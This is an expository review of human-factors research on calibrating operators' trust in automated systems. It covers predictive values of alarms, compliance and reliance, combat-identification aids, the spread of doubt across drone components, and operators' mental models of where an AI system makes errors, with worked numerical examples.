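# Calibrating operator trust to a machine's specific failure modes: reliability and benefit in human-machine teaming

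## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when researchers worried that some people followed computer advice even when it was plainly wrong, while others ignored their control systems and had accidents as a result. Bonnie Muir published a model of trust between people and machines in 1987, and a steady literature followed.

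An operator is the person who uses, directs or supervises an automated system and can act on its output, ignore it or override it. An operator could leave a perfect machine alone and switch off a useless one, but most working systems fall somewhere between, and it is hard to know when to believe a machine that is usually right. Knowing its overall success rate is a start, but that doesn't help the operator decide whether to believe it on the current task and in the current conditions, such as the weather.

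The question matters most in human-machine teaming, where a person and a partly autonomous system share a task and depend on each other's work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) sorts such teams by the person's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the machine takes no action until the person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person monitors its status and gives guidance. With a human out of the loop, it acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions, which may suit places where regular contact is impossible. For an uncrewed vehicle, contact usually means a datalink, the radio connection that carries commands out and brings position, status and pictures back. Datalinks fade and drop out, so a drone's performance may worsen from one day to the next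 even when nothing on board is faulty.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Aerospace and military researchers still use the definition of trust that Lee and See (2004) proposed in *Trust in Automation*. Under this definition, trust is an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the trusting person has something to lose. Because the definition requires only an expectation and a risk, it avoids the objection of some philosophers that the word doesn't fit machines, which cannot betray anyone. The risk is essential. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because they lose nothing if the model is wrong.

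Reliance means acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, in a chain they take from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller and means to use it, but has no time to engage it or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

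People also rely on machines they do not trust, sometimes because they have no choice (Raees and Papangelis, 2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). In the 2025 developer survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 84% of respondents were using AI tools or planning to, yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it (ADTmag, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Similarly, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, therefore object to studies that measure trust by counting accepted code suggestions. Time pressure alone can make a programmer accept a suggestion.

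Trustworthiness, unlike either of these, is a property of the machine. Jacovi and colleagues define it relative to a "contract", a particular behaviour that the user expects, and call a system trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. People can trust a system that lacks this capability or fail to trust one that has it. Lee and See describe cases of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

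Trust can be at the right level for the wrong reason. A doctor might trust a diagnostic program because its screens look polished. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so the doctor may well be right. But if the model got worse and the screens stayed the same, the doctor's trust would not change. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, and they propose detecting it by changing how well the machine works and seeing whether the user's trust changes too. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers similarly distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits the other party's real competence, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who arrives at the right level by luck has well-grounded trust without justification, which is harmless until the machine or its surroundings change.

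### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article gave the field much of its vocabulary. They defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Misuse includes complacency, which is checking a machine less than its failures warrant. They found a common cause of disuse in false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" to mean automating a job without due regard for the people who will have to work with the result. Designers and managers are responsible for abuse, although it can push operators into misuse or disuse.

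*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) provides a standard for judging over-reliance by comparing the gains and losses from relying on an automated aid with those from ignoring it. Failing to rely on the aid is disuse if relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss. Relying on it is misuse if ignoring it would turn out better. Whether a person should rely on an aid therefore depends on how well they would do without it, as well as on how well the aid performs. If all errors are equally serious, someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should rely on an aid that is right 70% of the time, but someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should not. A single bad outcome does not show whether relying on the aid was misuse, because a sensible decision to rely on a good aid will sometimes end in failure.

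In Lee and See's account, too much trust tends to lead to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust and reliance are only loosely connected, because workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. An understaffed crew may rely heavily on a system that its members don't much trust.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. Mehrotra and colleagues mention an early study that instead defined it as the relation between the user's reliance and the system's reliability, which replaces an attitude (trust) with a behaviour (reliance). They also find that there is still no agreed definition of "appropriate trust".

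If trust and capability share a scale, say from 0 to 1, calibration becomes a subtraction. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, gives the gap at time t as

Δₜ = Hₜ − Mₜ

where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The designer chooses a tolerance, τ. A gap no larger than τ in either direction counts as good calibration, a gap above τ is overtrust, and a gap below −τ is undertrust. Riskier work calls for a smaller τ.

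The formula is accurate only if the value of M is, and M depends on circumstances. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, treats calibration as whether trust and reliance follow actual capability under the conditions users meet. A high or low overall rating doesn't measure this. Lee and See have two further terms for what an overall rating misses.

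Resolution is how finely trust changes with the machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular component, function or moment instead of the whole system. A pilot who trusts an autopilot to hold altitude but doubts its automatic landing mode shows functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the surroundings. For example, an operator shows it by trusting a camera less in fog instead of going by its record over the year. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report on research for the US Air Force, extends the functional idea to several machines at once. An operator supervising four drones may judge each on its own performance, which Shaw calls component-specific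 trust, or may let one bad drone lower their opinion of the other three, which is system-wide trust.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors follow a pattern, so that it does well on one type of case and badly on another, a user who learns the pattern has good reason to believe it on some cases, even though its accuracy is still 50%. They conclude that trust in a model's correctness is about having access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

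### Two operators and one drone

An invented drone makes the arithmetic plain. Its datalink is good 80% of the time, and the drone then succeeds in 95% of its tasks. The link is degraded the other 20% of the time, and the drone then succeeds in 40%. Its overall success rate is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84

One operator knows this overall figure, ignores the link, and is always 84% confident in the drone. Another watches the link and is 95% confident when it is good and 40% when it is degraded.

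| State of the link | Share of tasks | Drone's success rate | Confidence, ignoring the link | Gap | Confidence, watching the link | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 95% | 84% | −11 points | 95% | 0 |
| Degraded | 20% | 40% | 84% | +44 points | 40% | 0 |
| All tasks | 100% | 84% | 84% | 0 | 84% | 0 |

Both operators' trust is right on average. The one who ignores the link slightly undertrusts the machine most of the time and severely overtrusts it the rest of the time, and these errors cancel exactly. If a questionnaire asked each operator for one overall rating, their ratings would be the same.

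The two operators differ in how well they can choose when to intervene. In 100 tasks the drone fails 16 times, 4 times with a good link and 12 times with a degraded one. The operator who watches the link and steps in whenever it degrades attends to 20 tasks and is there for 12 of the 16 failures. The operator who ignores the link has the same confidence in the drone on every task. This operator never intervenes if the rule is to step in when confidence falls below 50%, and intervenes in all 100 tasks if the threshold is 90%.

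An operator can notice that the link has degraded and still adjust too little. Suppose an operator is 86% confident when the link is good and 76% confident when it is degraded. The average is still 84%, but confidence drops only 10 points when the link degrades, while the drone's success rate drops 55. This is poor resolution, and under a 50% rule this operator never steps in either.

Even a well-informed operator cannot tell from the link display which 4 of the 80 tasks with a good connection will fail, or which 8 of the 20 tasks that prompt an intervention would succeed without one. Raees and Papangelis cite a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, which requires a person to distinguish correct from incorrect advice in each case and act accordingly. A link display isn't enough to meet that standard. Whether intervening is worthwhile also depends on the burden of an intervention and the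 harm from a failure, and the percentages measure neither.

### Where calibration is not enough

It also depends on whether the operator can do any better than the machine at that moment. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, notes conflicting findings on whether calibrated trust improves performance. It quotes an explanation from the researchers Erin Chiou and John Lee that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. The drone comes close to this, because a degraded link hampers the operator's commands as well as the drone's reports. An operator who plans to take over by remote control would be doing so when remote control works worst, and would have to step in some other way, such as postponing the task or giving the drone fuller instructions before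 the link fades. Chiou and Lee also point out that relying on a machine can be reasonable even when the person would do the job better, if it frees the person for something more important.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly that calibration presupposes that someone can establish whether the machine's output was correct, that the standard of correctness stays fixed, and that everyone has already agreed on the goals and options. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming, and an app recommends the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The recommendation was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but neither fact establishes whether distance was the right criterion. An AI adviser may also change what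 its user wants, which changes the standard for judging the adviser.

Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and most of the machines in the older literature handle such problems. A drone's task succeeds or fails, the link is good or bad, and an operator who has flown enough can count how often each happens. The same is more or less true of an alarm or a collision-avoidance system. It is much less true of an AI system that helps a commander decide what the mission should be, where it is hard to say what being right 84% of the time would mean.

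## Separate trust for separate signals and components

The drone operator in the invented example needed different levels of trust for a good link and a degraded one. Someone who works with an alarm needs two levels of trust even if conditions never change, because an alarm can be almost always right when it is silent and usually wrong when it sounds.

### Hit rates and predictive values

Researchers usually describe alarms with signal detection theory, which compares a detector's response with what was there. If a threat is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no threat, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) sorts the reliability figures computed from counts of these four outcomes into three kinds.

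| Figure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | How often the detector is right |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | Chance of an alarm, if there is a threat |
| Correct rejection rate | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + false alarms) | Chance of silence, if there is no threat |
| Positive predictive value | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | Chance of a threat, if the alarm sounds |
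| Negative predictive value | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | Chance of no threat, if the alarm is silent |

A machine's reliability can be described by its hit rate and correct rejection rate, or by its two predictive values. An operator hears the alarm before knowing whether there is a threat, so the useful figure is the predictive value, which is the probability that the threat is real given the alarm. Manufacturers and testers more often have the hit rate, because they can measure it by presenting the machine with known threats.

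The two can be very far apart. In Du and colleagues' example, an airport security officer has a detector that is right 95% of the time, both for bags that contain a threat and for bags that don't. Threats are in 1% of bags. In 10,000 bags, the detector would produce these results:

| | Threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

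The alarm sounds 590 times, and 95 of those bags contain a threat, which is about 16%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same answer:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Harmless bags are so common that false alarms on 5% of them far outnumber correct alarms on 95% of the dangerous ones. An officer who hears "95% accurate" and is 95% sure of each alarm badly overtrusts it. An officer who is also 95% sure that a bag is harmless when no alarm sounds slightly undertrusts the detector, because 9,405 of those 9,410 bags, or 99.95%, are harmless.

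A predictive value also depends on how common threats are where the detector is used. If threats were in 30% of bags, an alarm from the same machine would be right 89% of the time. An officer who moved between the two sites would need to adjust their trust in the alarm substantially, even though the machine was the same.

Du and colleagues give several reasons why people find this hard. People may not know the base rate (how common threats are), or they may know it but neglect it. They also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. The paper cites earlier research which found that people reason better from counts, such as 95 out of 590, than from percentages.

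An alarm that is right only 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. Opening the 590 bags that set off the alarm finds 95 threats, which is far less work than opening 10,000 bags to find 100. Du and colleagues say that the officer need only check 16 bags for every 100 alarms if one ignores how serious it is to miss a threat, but the officer can't know which 16 to check. The officer should therefore open every bag that sets off the alarm, even though any particular alarm is probably false.

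Designers can trade misses for false alarms without making the detector any better. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, separate a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells threats from non-threats, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. The usual measures of these are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

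c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the alarm sounds more readily. The baggage detector has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. If an engineer kept d′ the same and moved c by half a unit in either direction, 10,000 bags would give roughly these results:

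| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (c = −0.5) | 98 | 2 | 1,248 | 7% | 99.98% |
| Original (c = 0) | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 99.95% |
| Higher (c = 0.5) | 87 | 13 | 158 | 36% | 99.87% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more threats and adds about 750 false alarms. That may well be worth it in an airport, but 93% of alarms are then false, and the officers still have to take them seriously.

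### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

In 2004 the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of responding to an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the machine alerts, and reliance is taking no precautions as long as it is silent. Most later researchers also use "reliance" in this sense, which is narrower than the usual one, so "reliance on silence" is clearer.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value (how often alarms are right), because how often silence is right doesn't matter once an alarm has sounded. Reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value (how often silence is right). False alarms lower the positive value and misses lower the negative one. If people behaved this way, many false alarms would make them slow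 to respond to alarms but leave them relaxed in between. Many misses would keep them checking during silence, but they would still respond promptly to alarms.

Several experiments with simulated drones tested this idea. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems. The study linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance on silence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked during a similar task. One group had no automated monitor, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and the other with a high threshold that produced misses. The results were consistent with the two-response model.

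But false alarms turned out to have a broader effect than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise this line of work, misses reduced only people's reliance on silence, while false alarms reduced both that reliance and compliance with alarms. After too many false alarms, people stopped trusting the silence even when it was perfectly reliable.

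One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm interrupts the operator, who looks and finds nothing, but the operator may never find out about a miss because there is no alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both errors equally easy to notice. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether each contained a 3, which counted as a threat. Before each grid in the assisted blocks, a red light indicated a threat or a green light indicated none. After every answer, the students learned whether they had been right. For some groups, the red light was right 90% of the time and the green light was right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the others, the green light was right 90% of the time and the red light's accuracy varied.

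Red's accuracy affected how the students responded to green, but green's accuracy had no significant effect on how they responded to red. They relied on green when red was right 95% of the time, but gave it no weight when red was right only 75% of the time, although green was still right 90% of the time. Green was as visible as red and the students had feedback on both, so the simple version of the noticing explanation doesn't explain this result. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or that they fear causing a miss and stop relying on the absence of an alarm as soon as anything lowers their opinion of the machine.

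Each comparison involved only about 30 students, so finding no effect on compliance is weak evidence that there is none. A larger body of evidence fits Meyer's theory better. In the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier studies and found that people followed alarms without checking more often as the positive predictive value rose, and relied on silence more often as the negative predictive value rose. In Schuler's own experiments, people adjusted to the two values independently. Checking took their attention away from a second task, whereas Wiczorek's students saw the grid whatever the light showed. People may separate the two signals more carefully when unnecessary checking takes attention from other work, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

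The safest assumption for designers is that false alarms can do more harm than they appear to. They reduce operators' compliance with alarms, and in some settings they also make operators less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm, even when it reliably indicates that nothing is wrong. The same concern applies to machines that act instead of sounding an alarm, whose unwarranted actions pilots call nuisance activations.

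### An aid whose "friend" was always right

Canadian defence researchers studied a device whose two answers, "friend" and "unknown", deserve very different levels of trust. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the project's closing report, describes how it works. A unit on a soldier's gun sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Enemies and civilians don't reply because they have no transponder, but a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken doesn't reply either. In the simulated version, "friend" was always correct, while "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person.

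The right amount of trust in "unknown" depends on facts that a soldier cannot see. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and 10 of the friends have broken transponders. The device gives 40 "friend" answers, all correct, and 60 "unknown" answers, of which 50 (83%) are enemies. If 25 of the friends have broken transponders, only 67% of the "unknown" answers are enemies, but every "friend" answer is still correct. A soldier who reacted to the broken transponders by trusting the whole device less would trust "friend" too little.

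Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid's "unknown" response is. Participants in a simulation had to distinguish friends from enemies, and half were told how likely an "unknown" was to be an enemy. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance.

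To judge whether reliance was appropriate, the researchers calculated how willing an ideal participant would be to shoot after each answer, given the proportion of enemies and the points for right and wrong decisions. They compared this with how willing people actually were, to detect both too much reliance and too little. People's beliefs about reliability were related to their trust, and their trust was related to their reliance, but their beliefs and reliance were not closely related. This fits Lee and See's chain from belief to attitude to behaviour, and it suggests that a soldier can know the correct reliability figure without acting on it.

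How the display shows the aid's reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared a pie chart with a random mesh, and placed the reliability information either with the aid's answer or apart from it. Du and colleagues report that people relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friends from enemies, with the integrated display and with the mesh. Bryant describes the project's display experiment slightly differently, attributing better discrimination to a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and more appropriate reliance to integration. Both accounts therefore support showing reliability alongside the answer. A soldier may not look elsewhere to find out how reliable an "unknown" response is.

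In later work, the Canadian researchers told people which way an automatic target detector was biased. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Hollands as finding that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Detection was much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased. But agreeing with the detector's bias doesn't correct for it. A person who knows that a detector calls too many people soldiers should be more sceptical when it calls someone a soldier.

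### Which figure to give an operator

Du and colleagues compared the three kinds of reliability figure, analysing results from 60 university students who did two tasks in a drone simulation. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, which represented controlling the drones' level of flight. They also searched four photographs from the drones for a person. Each trial lasted 10 seconds. The students could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An automatic detector called out "Danger" if it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. The students could believe it or switch displays and check the photographs themselves.

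Every student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and 15 of each 50 contained a threat. The less reliable detector gave 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections. The more reliable one gave 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. One group of students learned each detector's overall success rate, another its predictive values, and another its hit and correct rejection rates, but no group learned the base rate.

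Each pair of numbers in this table gives the less reliable detector first and the more reliable one second. Compliance means reporting a threat without checking after an alarm, and reliance on silence means neither checking nor reporting a threat when there was no alarm.

| Information given | Figures | Trust, 0–100 | Compliance | Reliance on silence | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74% / 90% | 53 / 77 | 32% / 58% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
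| Predictive values | Alarm 54% / 78%, silence 92% / 97% | 53 / 72 | 18% / 48% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Hits 87% / 93%, rejections 69% / 89% | 59 / 70 | 33% / 55% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

The largest difference was in reliance on silence. With the less reliable detector, students who knew that silence was right 92% of the time relied on it in 84% of silent trials. Students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates relied on it in 38%, and spent much more time checking photographs with nobody in them. As a result, they did worse at the joystick task, and their total scores were significantly lower than those of both other groups. The kind of information made no significant difference to compliance or to how accurately students found threats.

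Knowing the predictive values made no significant difference to trust. With the less reliable detector, students who knew the overall rate and students who knew the predictive values both gave an average trust rating of 53, yet the first group relied on the detector's silence 47% of the time and the second group 84%. A single question about trust in "the detector" could not show this difference, because students were right to distrust its alarms and trust its silence.

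The silent trials in Du and colleagues' study all looked alike, so the best policy was to check all of them if checking was worth the effort, and none if it wasn't. The paper instead treats the predictive values as targets for behaviour, so that someone facing a silence that is right 92% of the time should rely on it in 92% of cases, which can't be quite right. The scoring suggests that checking wasn't worth the effort. A correct detection earned at most 5 points, and only 2 of the 26 silent trials hid a threat, so a check gained less than 0.4 points on average and took time away from a joystick task worth up to 10.

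With the less reliable detector, however, 11 of the 24 alarms were false, and reporting a false one scored nothing. Checking an alarm could therefore gain up to 2.3 points on average, minus any points lost through the delay. Checking looks sensible when an alarm is right 54% of the time and a check takes a few seconds, although Du and colleagues conclude that students checked alarms more than they should have. Some students admitted that they checked because the joystick task was boring. The experiment is good evidence that predictive values help people skip checks when a detector's silence is reliable, but it doesn't show that people should comply more with doubtful alarms.

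The predictive values also did not raise scores significantly more than the overall success rate did. The overall rate is cruder, but people can use it without further calculation, whereas hit rates require Bayes' rule and a base rate that the students had to guess. Predictive values might have a larger advantage in real work, where threats are usually much rarer than 30% and the machine is silent nearly all the time.

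Some studies had already found that disclosure did little good. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people supervising an automatic monitor whether it caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, and found no clear benefit compared with people in an earlier study who had not known. Du and colleagues point out that these figures were hit rates, the least usable kind. That doesn't explain the result of Fletcher and colleagues (2017), who gave people predictive values. They put rings on simulated sonar returns to show how likely each was to be a target, but the rings did not improve people's overall ability to tell targets from noise.

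How much people can find out for themselves may also matter. In Schuler's experiments, participants received feedback after each trial, and those who also had likelihood information adjusted only slightly faster than those without it. Operators can learn a good deal from experience if they see every outcome. A soldier who never finds out whether an "unknown" was a friend cannot learn this way, so a stated figure has more to add.

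### Whether doubt spreads to other components

Operators often judge several machines at once. When they doubt one, they may still trust the others (component-specific trust) or begin to doubt them too (system-wide trust). Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, ask which happens when a car's adaptive cruise control fails.

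Early experiments favoured the system-wide account. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one impression of how reliable the system was, rather than judging each aid separately.

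If operators simply average reliability across their aids, they will trust the good ones too little and the bad ones too much. With one aid that is right 100% of the time and another that is right 75% of the time, an averaging operator treats both as 87.5% reliable, which is 12.5 points too low for the first and 12.5 points too high for the second. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70% of the time, the average is about 96%. The operator then undertrusts each good aid by less than 4 points but overtrusts the bad one by about 26. In a large system, overtrust in the unreliable machine may therefore be the greater danger, although researchers mostly describe the spread of doubt as a problem for reliable machines.

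Later studies used more aids. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes one experiment with four gauges and another with eight. In both, one unreliable aid still reduced trust in the others. The eight-gauge study, by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), found that false alarms reduced trust in the other aids more than misses did.

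Rice and colleagues then ran two online surveys. In one, 94 Americans imagined a flight, and some imagined that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people reported less trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitors. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light lowered their trust in systems such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes. How negatively people felt about automated devices failing was the only personal characteristic surveyed that predicted how far their doubt spread, and it explained 21% of the variation in one survey and 18% in the other.

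These failures were imagined, and the respondents were passengers and drivers, not trained operators. They were not obviously wrong to doubt the other devices, since they knew nothing about them. An airline that lets its oxygen masks drop by accident may also be careless about maintaining its flaps, so a passenger can reasonably suspect both. Doubting other components after one fails is clearly an error only if the components fail independently or the operator already has good evidence about each one. In the gauge experiments, people had separate experience of each aid, so their responses are harder to justify.

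### Thirteen fighter pilots

Lyons, Mator and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect among people who do this kind of work. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, a pilot supervised four drones, reported any unusual behaviour, and then chose one drone to attack a ground target. One drone was faulty in four of the scenarios, and all of them worked perfectly in the other two.

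*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper's slides on the study's design, describes a fairly mild fault in which the drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. After each scenario, the pilots rated their trust in the drones on seven-point scales. The researchers also varied whether all four drones were of the same type or two were called "SNAKE" and two "LION", in case a difference in type helped pilots distinguish between them.

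Each pilot made 24 observations of drones. Four were of faulty drones, 12 of reliable drones flying alongside a faulty one, and 8 of drones in scenarios with no faults. If doubt about a faulty drone spreads to the others, pilots should trust the second group less than the third. Dolan reports no significant difference. The faulty drones demanded more mental effort. Naming the drones differently had no detectable effect, though Joseph Lyons, the lead author, said the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the difference.

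A study of 13 people can rule out a large effect much better than a small one. Suppose the change in trust varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. If the observed average change were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 0.6. A study of this size would detect a true average fall of half a point less than 40% of the time, and a fall of about 0.85 points 80% of the time. Collecting 24 observations from each pilot makes each pilot's average more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between pilots.

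So if one lagging drone typically made pilots stop trusting all four, the study would very probably have shown it. It could have missed a modest loss of trust, or a large loss in a few pilots. The latter is a real possibility, since doubt spread further in some of Rice's respondents than in others. Lyons similarly calls it one study with a small sample that other researchers need to replicate.

The study also can't show that expertise made the difference, because no students flew the same scenarios and the comparison is with different people doing a different task. The pilots' judgement was easier in at least one respect, since they could see which drone was lagging and the air battle manager told them if they missed it. The students watching gauges had to work out each aid's reliability from a series of right and wrong answers. The drone's fault also corrected itself, and it wasn't a false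 alarm, which was the kind of error that spread doubt most strongly in the eight-gauge experiment. Pilots may be better than students at keeping their trust separate, or anyone may be able to do it when the faulty machine is plainly identified. An experiment that put both groups in the same simulator, with and without the air battle manager, could distinguish these explanations.

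## How operators learn where a machine fails

Most operators have less help in spotting a faulty machine than those fighter pilots did. They must either work out from a machine's successes and failures which situations it handles badly, or be taught. Holstein and Satzger (2025) point out in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that research on people working with AI has mostly focused on designing the AI and the collaboration, and has treated the person as "fixed". But operators learn about a machine by using it, and they also forget some of what they knew.

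### Mental models and error boundaries

A mental model is a person's picture of how something behaves. Some operators know how their machine works inside, but the part of the model that matters most for trust is their expectation of which situations the machine will succeed in and which it will fail in. A driver might expect cruise control to work on a clear motorway and fail in heavy rain.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define such a map for an AI system that recommends an action, which a person then accepts or overrides. The system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They write it as a function

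f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

where x is the case, h(x) is the system's recommendation, and the value is true if the recommendation is correct. The person's mental model is a similar function

m(x′) → {true, false}

where x′ is whatever the person can see of the case, and the value is true if the person trusts the system to get it right. Wherever m and f differ, the person either accepts a wrong recommendation or rejects a correct one.

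The operator and the system often have different information. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medicine, a fact missing from the electronic records, while the system may have recent test results that the doctor hasn't seen. Machine failures that depend on something hidden from the operator look random, even if they follow a regular pattern. Without a link display, an operator of the invented drone would see 16 tasks in 100 fail for no apparent reason.

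A mental model can also cover too many cases or too few. Suppose a system fails on small circles. Someone who distrusts it on all small shapes has over-generalised, and someone who distrusts it only on small red circles has what Bansal and colleagues call an over-fitted model. Experience probably corrects the second mistake more easily, because a person who trusts a machine where it fails will eventually see it fail, while a person who always takes over where it would have succeeded may never find out.

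### Simple and consistent failures are easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues studied this learning with an online game. Paid workers watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that gave the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The right answers were random, so workers could learn when to believe Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

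Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a version of the game in which Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted every answer would earn, on average,

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents

per object, the same as a worker who always computed. Knowing Marvin's overall accuracy is therefore worth nothing in this game. A worker who knew the error boundary exactly would accept the correct 80% and compute the rest, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object.

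*Beyond Accuracy* describes how one worker learned when to override Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red ones. She then lost money on several small blue circles before she began overriding Marvin on those too. After one more mistake with a small red circle, she treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. The rule involved only two features, and she had feedback after every decision.

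Other workers faced less consistent rules. The researchers varied how often Marvin made mistakes on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that didn't, with 25 workers in each condition. The last column of this table applies the game's payoffs to those error rates.

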